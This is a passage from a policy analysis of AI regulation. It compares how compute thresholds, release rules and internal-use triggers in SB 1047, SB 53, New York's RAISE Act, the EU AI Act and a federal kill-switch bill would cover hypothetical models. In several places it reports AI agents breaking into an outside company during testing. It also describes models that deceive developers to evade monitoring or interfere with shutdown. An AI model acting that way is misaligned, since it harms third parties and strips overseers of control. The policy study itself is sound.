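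Newsom's objection about smaller models is strongest for Model D. Neither the executive order nor SB 1047 would have covered it, because it falls below the compute threshold despite matching larger models. Starting in 2027, a California agency could have lowered the bill's compute threshold but not its $100 million minimum cost, so a cheap model made by distillation would have stayed outside the bill. The order's reports on computing clusters might have identified the developer if it owned enough hardware, but would not have revealed anything about the model.

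### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (July 2026) would revive part of SB 1047's shutdown duty, but not its timing. The bill's posted text, dated ten days before its introduction, would have the Department of Homeland Security require certain companies to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users, and shut the model down. SB 1047's definition of a full shutdown expressly included training, while the House bill's list doesn't mention it, though officials would have to consider requiring companies to be able to limit a model's computing power.

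Unlike SB 1047, the bill would let the department order a shutdown without going to court first. The department could do so after determining that a serious incident had occurred, such as a model interfering with an instruction to shut it down, or causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage that its developer did not intend. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and disobedience could cost it up to $20 million a day. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the company would carry out the order, and officials would have no direct access to its servers.

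*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) describes the bill as binding "developers of the most powerful AI systems", but the bill's text covers only companies that operate a system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, supply it to third parties, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The shutdown duty would therefore reach a new company only after it had entered the market. If the bill became law and a new company released its first such system in March 2028, earning $600 million from it by December, the duty would apply from January 2029, about ten months after release and perhaps more than a year after training.

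The bill would probably cover an established company such as OpenAI from the outset because of its existing products. The duty then applies to "a covered technology of such covered entity", which a court could read to include the company's unreleased models, because the definition of covered technology depends only on the cost of the computing power. On that reading, the developer of Model B would need to be able to shut the model down if the company also sold another successful model, but not if it sold nothing.

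The exclusion for incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing" may also have a gap, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The department could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once OpenAI's agents left that environment and broke into Hugging Face, or once Model C reached an outside company's computers. The developer would answer that the whole episode was "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

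Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research organization, rejects the approach. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says the government is very unlikely to be able to use such a law immediately to deal with a cyber intrusion. He also fears that companies would do only what the rule requires, when they might otherwise compete on safety. His doubt about speed is well founded for emergency orders, because the department must first consult two other parts of the government and determine that an incident has occurred. It is a weaker objection to the duty to build the controls, because a company could use them within minutes on its own initiative. SB 1047 relied mainly on that duty and required the controls before the model existed.

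The coverage of the bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, could also change after enactment. The department would have to update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology within 90 days and every year after that. Officials would have to consider the need to include companies whose activities could advance AI capabilities in national security, a description that fits a developer with nothing on sale. They could perhaps drop the revenue test, so that the shutdown duty would start at internal use or even training, but a company would surely challenge a rule that went that far beyond the definitions Congress had passed.

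## Training compute as the measure that brings a model under the law

Executive Order 14110, SB 1047 and the EU AI Act all use the amount of computation used in training to identify the models they cover. A law that binds developers before training has few other measures to use, because the model has no test scores, users or sales yet. But the developer has already decided roughly how large the model will be and how much data it will learn from, which is enough to estimate the computation.

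*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a compute threshold as a possible "regulatory trigger". In most laws, the threshold only determines which models are covered, and another event, such as a sale, determines when a duty must be met. But the EU AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP for both purposes, because the provider's two-week deadline for notifying the Commission also depends on it.

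### Estimating a run before it happens

The usual approximation for a language model is

*C* = 6*ND*

where *C* is the training computation in FLOP, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. For each token, the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, which gives six. Some models use only part of the network for each token, and for these *N* counts only the active parameters.

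Suppose a company plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 42 trillion tokens. Then *C* = 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13), or about 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, just over California's threshold. With 2 percent less data, the model would fall just under it.

Outsiders can use the same method when a developer publishes both a model's parameter count and the number of tokens used to train it. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI models, used it to estimate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. With 405 billion parameters, that estimate implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

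A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware. An H100, an Nvidia chip commonly used for training, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but in practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If 100,000 of them run at 40 percent of their maximum, they perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second. At that rate, a training run passes 10^25 FLOP in about three days and 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

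At these speeds, a law can't sensibly wait for a run to cross the threshold. If the EU's two-week notice period began only at 10^25 FLOP, the developer in this example could send its notice on day 17, when the run had already used nearly 6 × 10^25. The AI Act therefore starts the period when a provider learns that the threshold "will be met". SB 53 similarly covers a developer that "intends to use" enough computing power, and Biden's order covered companies that showed an intent to develop a large model.

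A duty based on planned compute is only as reliable as the company's estimate. The Commission's guidelines allow an error of 30 percent either way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). A company could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that ends up using 10^25 and still be within the permitted error. The cluster above would take about 14 hours to perform the extra computation. In such a case, the provider's duty to keep monitoring its total compute matters more than its first estimate.

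### The argument over compute in 2024

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended the then-new thresholds in the American order and the EU Act as a first filter. They accepted that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More computation tends to reduce a model's loss (its error in predicting data). Lower loss tends to bring greater capabilities, and more capable models tend to pose greater risks, but none of these relationships is exact.

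They defended the measure mostly on practical grounds. A developer can estimate compute before training, and a cloud company can confirm it without seeing the model's design or data. Cheating is also difficult, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. A benchmark score, by contrast, may be adjustable without changing much else. More compute also costs more money, so a high threshold spares most universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million and of 10^26 at about $70 million, on assumptions they called rather optimistic.

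Because compute is a crude measure, they wanted light duties to depend on it. Compute would determine which developers must notify the government and test their models, and the test results would then determine which safeguards they need. They would allow a few precautions based on compute alone, such as strong security during a large training run, if the developer could later drop any that proved unnecessary. SB 1047's duties before training mostly fit this approach, but the Training Authorization in *Certified Safe* does not, because it would let a regulator delay a run for its size before anyone had evidence about the model.

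In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. When she wrote, no model in public use exceeded the American threshold, so nobody had observed what happens at that scale. Larger models produced more toxic text and memorized more private data, but researchers had found these effects in models far below either threshold.

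Hooker also pointed out that small models were beating much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of its parameters. Parameter counts somewhat exaggerate the gap in training compute, because a small model can make up part of it by training on more tokens. Aya 23 is also a product of Cohere, the AI company whose research arm Hooker led and which made a similar case to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*. Still, better data and training methods had clearly reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance.

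Hooker also complained that the laws didn't specify how to count FLOP, which left loopholes. The EU's 2025 guidelines have since addressed much of this with an annex on what to count.

The two sides disagreed more about what compute should be used for than about the evidence. Hooker recommended an index built from several measures of performance, which would probably identify dangerous models better, but a regulator can't calculate it until there is a model to measure. Her evidence is therefore a strong argument against using compute to judge how dangerous a model is, but a much weaker one against using it to determine who must send a notice before training.

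The same difficulty affects Newsom's demand, in his veto of SB 1047, that the law take a system's actual risks into account. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that a regime without thresholds would be "impractically onerous" and would hurt start-ups. If a law has no easy way to rule out harmless models, many small developers have to test theirs just to show that the law shouldn't apply.

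### Reasoning models and computation at use

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because later training usually added about 1 percent to the total and developers repeated it so often that measuring it each time would be a burden. They knew that later training could improve a model as much as a five- to 20-fold increase in pre-training compute would, but thought regulators should account for this when testing the model.

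That advice became outdated around September 2024, when developers found ways to get much more from reinforcement learning by training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that these methods let a company cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million. Epoch also cites an estimate that developers could increase this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1 percent of pre-training would match it in eight months.

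GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, was the most prominent result. Each earlier version of GPT had used about 100 times more compute than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that on this trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pre-training. Epoch concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks.

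GPT-5, OpenAI's best model at the time, may have fallen below the threshold that California adopted the month after its release. Epoch's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-5 probably used less compute. The GPT-4.5 figure is inferred from benchmark scores, though, and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The fall in training compute was probably temporary. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had learned to use the new methods at scale, and according to Axios, GPT-6 Astra required the company's largest run so far. A compute threshold still seems likely to cover the strongest models, because a company that wants to lead has good reason to combine the new methods with all the chips it can get. It is less likely to cover models that reach the same level a year later with a fraction of the compute.

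A model can also become more capable after training if it uses more computation for each answer, for example by reasoning for longer or by producing many answers and keeping the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, warned that a model below a threshold could match models above it this way, which "threatens to break" the whole approach. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in an ordinary design might need only 10^24 in one that relies heavily on computation when answering. Such a model would be at a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of California's.

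How much a model can gain from more computation per task is uncertain. Some systems have kept improving with 10,000 times more, but Ord doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of 100,000 times more. At some point extra computation stops helping, and getting past that point takes further research.

None of the regimes that *Beyond Training* compares bases a duty on how much computation a model uses when it runs. Such a duty would be hard to write because, as Ord notes, the threshold would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. The same model could be below the threshold when it answers a customer's question in two seconds and above it when it works on a research problem for a week. Before training, the developer may not know which kind of work the model will mostly do.

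### How many models exceed the thresholds

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, contains 33 publicly known models with estimated training compute of 10^25 FLOP or more. Another 22 probably fall below that level, but Epoch can't rule them out. Only two models have estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

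Epoch rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. For many of the others, it worked backwards from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Developers know their own figures, so they can still comply, but an outsider often can't tell from a finished model whether it crossed the threshold. The checks by cloud companies that Heim and Koessler had in mind would have to take place while the chips are running.

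Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP released by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent range of 103 to 306. For models above 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81 and the range is 45 to 148. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios from about 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

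Both forecasts extrapolated trends from before most of the shift to reasoning models, so they could overstate how many developers need such large runs. They could also understate how many models a law would cover, because both leave out models that companies never reveal. Kumar and Manning assumed that in 2025 and 2026 only 40 percent of computation for AI would go into training models for public release. The rest would go to answering users and running experiments, and would include any large run for a model like Model B.

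According to the forecasts, a threshold chosen to cover a handful of exceptional models will, within a few years, also cover many unexceptional ones. The EU's AI Office could end up reading reports on more than 100 models, most of them far behind the best.

### Other ways to choose which models count

Legislators can change how they count compute, move the threshold, or use a different measure. These alternatives differ most in whether a developer can know before training starts if the law will cover its model.

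| Measure | Can the developer know it before training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planned pre-training compute | Yes, approximately | Misses models that rely on later training, distillation or computation at use |
| Cumulative compute, including later training and earlier models | Partly, since later runs may depend on results | Needs records that may belong to another company |
| Capability tests | No | Needs a model to test |
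| Number of users | No | Misses models with no outside users |
| Company revenue | Yes | Misses developers with nothing on sale |
| Company spending on AI research | Yes | Says little about any particular model |
| Compute relative to the largest run so far | Yes, if developers disclose their runs | Drops older models that are still dangerous |

The smallest change to this measure is to count compute cumulatively. SB 53 adds the compute used for later modifications to that of the original training run. The EU's guidelines also count the compute used to produce synthetic data (training text that a model writes), even if the developer discards the data, and the compute used to train any existing model whose parameters the developer starts from. They exclude publicly available synthetic data, evaluations, failed experiments, and auxiliary models such as those that score answers during reinforcement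 learning.

Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data adds little to a model's total. A model with *N* parameters uses about 2*N* operations to produce a token. If a model with 400 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens for a smaller one to learn from, that adds 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. Almost all the computation went into training the larger model, and Epoch asks whether that should count toward the smaller model's total. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the guidelines count the original model's compute when a developer distills it.

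The rule for companies that modify someone else's model is looser. Such a company becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a company that can't find out the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of pre-training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so most modifiers will never come near a third, including any that remove a model's safeguards.

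Capability tests measure something much closer to the danger than training compute does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which treats pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong, defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. This definition would cover a model that performs well after training on little compute, and leave out one that performs poorly after training on a lot. But nobody can test a model that is only planned. A developer could first apply the definition during training, to snapshots of the model, which may perform much worse than the finished version.

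Revenue and spending are easy to establish in advance, but they measure a company, so they suit laws that regulate developers better than laws that regulate particular models. SB 53 uses revenue only to decide which frontier developers have the heavier duties. A spending test, like the one in the framework behind Anthropic's bill, would also cover a company that sells nothing.

The amount of computation needed to reach a threshold based on training cost rises as computation gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys from AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, SB 1047's minimum of $100 million would have bought twice as many operations after about two years and four times as many after about four. Models trained with just over 10^26 operations would have stopped being covered by the bill as they became cheaper to train, even if California had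 never changed the 10^26 threshold. This would have spared smaller companies, even though the models would have been just as capable.

Legislators could also revise the threshold, but they might well have reasons to lower it and to raise it at the same time. Heim and Koessler observe that better training methods are a reason to lower it, because a model then needs less computation to reach the same capability. There is reason to raise it if models above the threshold turn out to be fairly harmless, or if many small developers start to cross it.

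Tying the threshold to the largest training run so far would keep the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. With Grok-3 as the largest, the threshold would have been 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer could compare its planned training compute with that threshold, provided that nobody was secretly training a larger model.

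Hooker proposes setting the threshold at a percentile of the models that developers release each year. This would be hard to apply before training, because a company would need to know what its competitors were about to release. It also assumes that a model's danger depends on how it compares with other models. A model that can help someone attack a power grid doesn't become safer when a rival trains a bigger one, although defenses may have improved by then.

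### Models B and D

A count of Model D's own training compute leaves out the training of the stronger model whose outputs it learned from, and the large amount of computation it uses for each answer. If the same company made both models, the EU's cumulative rule would probably add the stronger model's training compute to Model D's total and put it over 10^25 FLOP. If Model D's developer only bought answers from a competitor, it may not know how much computation the competitor used to train its model. It is unclear whether the rule on distillation applies to a model that a company has only queried, and the computation used to generate the purchased answers would add little to Model D's total.

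The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk, including after an alert from its scientific panel, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. This is probably the best way to bring Model D under the law, but it works only once the model exists and someone outside the company knows what it can do. Before training, the plan for Model D would look much like the plans for many harmless models of the same size. A law could set the threshold low enough to cover all of these models, which would be tolerable if developers only had to file a short notice but hard to defend if they needed a permit.

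A compute threshold covers Model B much more easily than a release rule does. The model's parameters, training tokens and chips are the same whether the company sells it or keeps it in-house for two years, so a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP crosses the threshold either way. A release rule doesn't cover the model if the company never decides to release it. For anyone worried about unreleased models, this is the main advantage of using compute, and it holds even if compute is an imprecise measure of danger.

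Exceeding the compute threshold does not by itself trigger a duty that begins at market entry. SB 53 would cover Model B's developer, for example, but would never require it to publish a transparency report.

Training compute is also a poor guide to what a model does after training. If Model B had a tenth of the 100,000-chip cluster to itself for two years, working at the same rate, it would perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations while writing code and running experiments. That is two and a half times California's training threshold, but none of it would count toward the threshold unless the company used the results to train another model.

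## Internal use as a trigger of its own

A law can also attach duties to the point when a company's staff start using a model for real work. SB 1047 would have done so for any use beyond training and evaluation, and the EU AI Act does so for systems that a developer puts into service for its own use. Among the laws and bills they compare, Kwon and Casper consider California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) the most explicit about internal use. Neither explicitly makes the first day of internal use a trigger, and the closest provision in California's law depends on an adverb that the law does not define.

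### SB 53's duties before release

Under SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run meant to use more than 10^26 operations. A company that has only planned such a run is not yet covered.

But this status alone brings few duties that matter before release. A frontier developer must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models, and it must report critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million counting affiliates, must also have a framework for managing risk and regularly send the state summaries of risk from internal use. If Model B's developer is an independent laboratory funded by investors rather than revenue, it can use the model in-house for two years without sending any summaries.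 If the same laboratory belongs to a large technology company, it must send one every three months.

This gap appeared while the bill was going through the legislature. According to a California Legislature committee analysis, the July 2025 draft covered anyone who had started a training run of more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. The committee proposed a revenue test of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups. The final law set the figure at $500 million. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists limiting the frameworks to large frontier developers among the changes.

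A large frontier developer must publish its framework and follow it. Three of the ten topics the framework must cover concern models before release: how the company protects unreleased weights, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use (including the risk that a model gets around oversight), and how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

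The last of these comes closest to a trigger at internal use, but it works indirectly. It requires a company to describe how it approaches reviews before staff start working with a model, and then to comply with that description, but it does not require the review itself. If a company promises a review before more than 100 employees get access, it must complete the review before the 101st does. Another company could promise one before "sustained operational reliance", which would leave the timing of the duty open to dispute.

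The framework might also not cover early snapshots, because a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. If staff start using a snapshot when the run has reached 6 × 10^25, the company is already a frontier developer, but the snapshot is arguably not yet a frontier model. The gap closes once the run passes the threshold, but if a company hands out snapshots during training, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, the framework could still miss the first weeks of use.

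The regular summaries must cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the company has to summarize the assessments it has made, and its own framework largely determines how many it makes. The stricter July draft would have required developers to publish these assessments on their websites, on a schedule specified in days. Under the final law, the summaries go confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public records requests.

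### What counts as deployment

Under California law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Without this exception, a company would have to publish a transparency report before the outside tests that the report is supposed to summarize.

The words "primary purpose" should exclude most limited releases from the exception. Anthropic's partners received Claude Mythos Preview for defensive security work, so supplying it to them would count as deployment even if they also sent back useful findings about the model.

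The law is less clear about who counts as a third party. Suppose the developer of Model B lets 200 engineers from a contracting firm use it to write product code. The contractors are a separate business and are not evaluating the model, so this looks like deployment, and the developer would owe a transparency report for a model it regards as purely in-house. A sister company is harder to classify, because the law counts affiliates' revenue together with the developer's but does not specify whether an affiliate is a third party. A large corporate group could therefore use a model in all its businesses and argue that it had never deployed the model.

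### Incidents during internal use

The duty to report critical safety incidents applies whether or not the developer has released the model, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether internal use was involved. But the definition of an incident is narrow, and three of the four kinds require harm to have already occurred: unauthorized access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control that leads to death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

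The fourth kind is more relevant to internal use because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. A developer that finds a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, has to decide for itself whether each one meets these conditions.

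OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face within the law's first year, which tested this definition. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the break-in, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both SB 53 and SB 1047, considers the omission a mistake. A break-in at one company causes no bodily injury and probably much less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth kind of incident in the definition could have applied, and only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in the required way.

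The July draft would have been more likely to cover both the break-in and Model C's accident, because it included loss of control that caused "damage to rights in money or property". The duty to report already applied before release, so the failure in both cases was in the wording rather than the timing.

Developers have 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for company lawyers, notes that the law does not define "discover" and advises companies to define it themselves. An engineer may notice odd behavior in a log on Monday, and a safety team may agree three weeks later that it was deception. Depending on the company's definition, the 15 days could start only when the safety team agrees.

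None of this applies to Model D, which falls below the compute threshold, even if another model qualifies its developer as a large frontier developer. The law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving such models.

### New York's differences

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate copies most of California's definitions, including "deploy" and its exception for evaluators. It also repeats the phrase about using a model extensively in-house but does not define that phrase.

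| Matter | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | The same, but the state must agree to any other schedule |
| Sharing those summaries | The law lets officials pass on incident and whistleblower reports, and does not list the summaries | Officials may pass them to other government bodies |
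| Registration | None | Large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | No equivalent protection |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks required by the New York and California laws as identical. They cover the same topics, but California requires a company to explain how it "approaches" each one, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A statement of principles could more easily satisfy California's requirement than New York's.

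New York's deadline for incident reports also mostly solves the problem of discovery. If the engineer's log on Monday already supports a reasonable belief that a critical incident has occurred, the 72 hours start on Monday, whatever the safety team decides later.

Registration is the only duty in either law that a company must meet before it develops a model. The registration statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the company must renew it at least every two years. The statement does not list models, so officials could identify Model B's developer without learning that Model B exists.

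The wording is also slightly circular for a newcomer. A company becomes a frontier developer only once it starts training, but a large frontier developer must file before developing a model. A company with $600 million in revenue and no previous frontier model would do best to file before its first run, because otherwise it would be in breach as soon as training began.

The RAISE Act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. If the developer trains Model B in Texas and only staff in California use it, the Act does not apply. If two engineers in Manhattan use it over a network, the state could argue that the model operates partly in New York, even though the chips that run it are elsewhere.

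Unlike California's law, New York's gives officials a fairly direct way to resolve the ambiguity about extensive use, because the new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to three definitions by January 2027, but all three concern which models and developers the law covers rather than extensive use.

### How much depends on "extensively"

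Kwon and Casper say the most notable gap in both laws is that neither defines when internal use is extensive. They ask whether it depends on how long or how much staff use a model, how closely the company connects it to other systems, or how far the company relies on its output. These measures give different answers when, for example, ten researchers let a model start training runs overnight, because few people use it but the consequences are large.

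The gap affects less of each law than their account suggests. The word "extensively" appears only in the passage on reviews before a decision to deploy a model or use it in-house. The passages on managing risk from internal use and on the periodic summaries refer simply to "internal use", so a company can't withhold a summary of an assessment by arguing that only a few people use the model. But it can use that argument to postpone the review, the one safeguard that might stop staff from using a dangerous model in the first place.

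### Model B has no first day

Suppose that in January, ten researchers test Model B on old coding problems. In February, one of them keeps a function that the model wrote during a test, because it works. By April, 40 engineers are doing this most days. By June, the model starts experiments at night, and staff plan the next day's work around the results. In September, the model launches training runs for its successor.

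The company first relied on the model's output in February, but only for one function. By September, its use was extensive under any interpretation. No manager had to approve a change from testing to use in between, so a review that depends on such a decision might never happen. Kwon and Casper observe that assessment before deployment usually relies on a checkpoint, but an in-house model may gradually get more tasks and permissions without passing through one.

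A model also changes during internal use. Kwon and Casper give the example of a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it every day through February while adding tools and changing how staff work with it. If the company classifies each change as immaterial, it may have no duty to disclose anything by March, even though the system has become quite different.

Small changes can add up to a large one without any of them counting as material. Suppose the company counts a change as material if it raises Model B's score on an internal test by 5 percent, and each week's fine-tuning raises the score by 1 percent over the week before. No single week's change is material, but the score is about 1.14 times the original after 13 weeks (1.01^13) and about 1.68 times after a year (1.01^52). If the company instead compares each version with the last one it assessed, the increase passes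 5 percent in the fifth week. Neither state requires this second method, though it takes little extra work because the company runs the same test and only changes the baseline.

For Model B the position is worse than in Kwon and Casper's example. The laws require companies to explain how they decide that they have "substantially modified" a model because that decision determines when they must publish a new transparency report, but a report is due only on deployment. Even if the company admitted that Model B had changed completely since January, it would have no report to publish, because it has no plans to supply the new version to anyone. The state would routinely learn of the change only through the periodic summaries, and only if the company had assessed the model again.

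The summaries contain no test data or logs either, so officials mostly have to trust the company's description. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem behind this. An official needs to know how much computation went into a model and what staff do with it to establish that a law covers it, but usually can't demand this information until the law is known to apply. An insider could provide it, but California's whistleblower protection covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which might leave out the engineers who use Model B all day and know it best.

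### Defining the start of internal use

A law triggered by internal use needs to specify an event that someone can date. Kwon and Casper suggest three functional tests: whether the model does consequential work that the company relies on, whether it has access to sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. They also suggest a mechanical test, a threshold for the total computation a model performs in use. Functional tests fit the risk better, in their view, but depend on reports that regulators can't easily check. A mechanical test is easier to check but can include harmless use or miss dangerous use.

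A useful way to compare the tests for internal use is to ask whether outsiders could verify the result. SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider the same question when it reviews the law's definitions of covered models and companies.

| Internal use begins when | What an outsider would have to check | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| The company relies on the model's work | Which outputs staff kept, and what they did with them | High: logs, code records and interviews |
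| The model gets access to sensitive systems | Who granted which permissions, and when | Moderate: access records, plus a check that they are complete |
| The model runs with reduced safeguards | How the version in use responds to harmful requests | Moderate to high: inspectors need to test the model itself |
| Total computation in use passes a limit | How long the company ran the model, and on how many chips | Fairly low for the total, higher if testing is exempt |

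Reliance best describes what people mean by internal use, and a trigger based on it would apply to Model B in February. Some of the evidence is easy to find, since software companies record every change to their code and could mark the ones a model wrote. But much reliance leaves no such record. For example, a researcher may ask the model which of six experiments to run and then run the one it recommends. An inspector would have to read conversations and ask people about their decisions to show that this happened, and the company could always describe the arrangement as a pilot.

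Access produces better records, because a company that lets a model change production code or start training runs normally has to create an account or grant a permission, and the system records the date. Legislators would need to list the systems that count, such as training clusters, model weights, product code and users' data. It would be wise to include the open internet too, so that the trigger covers Model C, which harms an outside company during a test while nobody relies on its work. An access trigger would miss a model that only gives advice. If Model B designed its successor in a chat window and staff typed in every command, Model B might never need a permission of its own.

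A test based on reduced safeguards needs a baseline. For Model A, an inspector could compare the version that staff use with the version on sale. Model B has no version on sale, so the law would have to set its own standard for refusals or monitoring. The test would clearly cover Model C, which has no refusal training. It would also cover much safety research, because evaluators use models without refusal training to measure what a model can do. A model with its refusals intact can still do serious damage if the harmful step looks like ordinary engineering.

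A limit on computation in use would count the total operations a model performs as it runs. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP and Model B uses 400 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 8 × 10^11 operations. Model B could process 1.25 × 10^12 tokens before the duties begin. Ten copies that each process 50 tokens a second would take about 79 years to reach the limit, so a small trial would never trigger it. Ten thousand copies would take 29 days. Kwon and Casper note that this kind of limit would be hard to game and would also cap exposure to security risks before a company has to comply.

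A meter measures how much a model does, which is only loosely related to how dangerous that activity is. For example, ten copies could break into another company's network on their first afternoon. A company could also divide the work among several variants of Model B, each below the limit, unless the law required their use to be added together. Large evaluations would also count toward the total. If the legislature exempted them, officials would again have to distinguish tests from use, which the meter was supposed to avoid.

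Access seems the best single test, because it leaves dated records and concerns what a model can affect. A limit on computation could serve as a backstop for models that only advise. Under both tests, Model A's duties would begin when its developer first connected it to product code, probably within days of the start of its six months in-house. Model B's would begin in June at the latest, when it started running experiments. Neither date depends on anyone admitting that the testing was over. Inspectors, or at least auditors, would still need to check the records, and neither state's current law provides for that.

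### The law in practice

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but outsiders have little way to judge whether its duties on internal use work. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. The law does not require a similar report on the summaries of internal-use risk assessments that developers send to the office.

The main public accusation under the law so far concerns releases. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control. The group could make this claim because outsiders can see when a model is released and whether the assessments have been published. Nobody outside the state government could tell if a confidential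 summary was missing. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), but the state first has to learn of the violation.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by a team led by Scott Singer, defends the general approach of SB 53. It presents the law as a response to a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench bad policy and waiting can leave people exposed to serious risks. The law therefore relies on companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report calls this a critical first step, but says California must still strengthen its capacity for evaluation, ensure that the government receives enough information about serious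 incidents, and respond to recursive self-improvement, where AI fully automates AI research.

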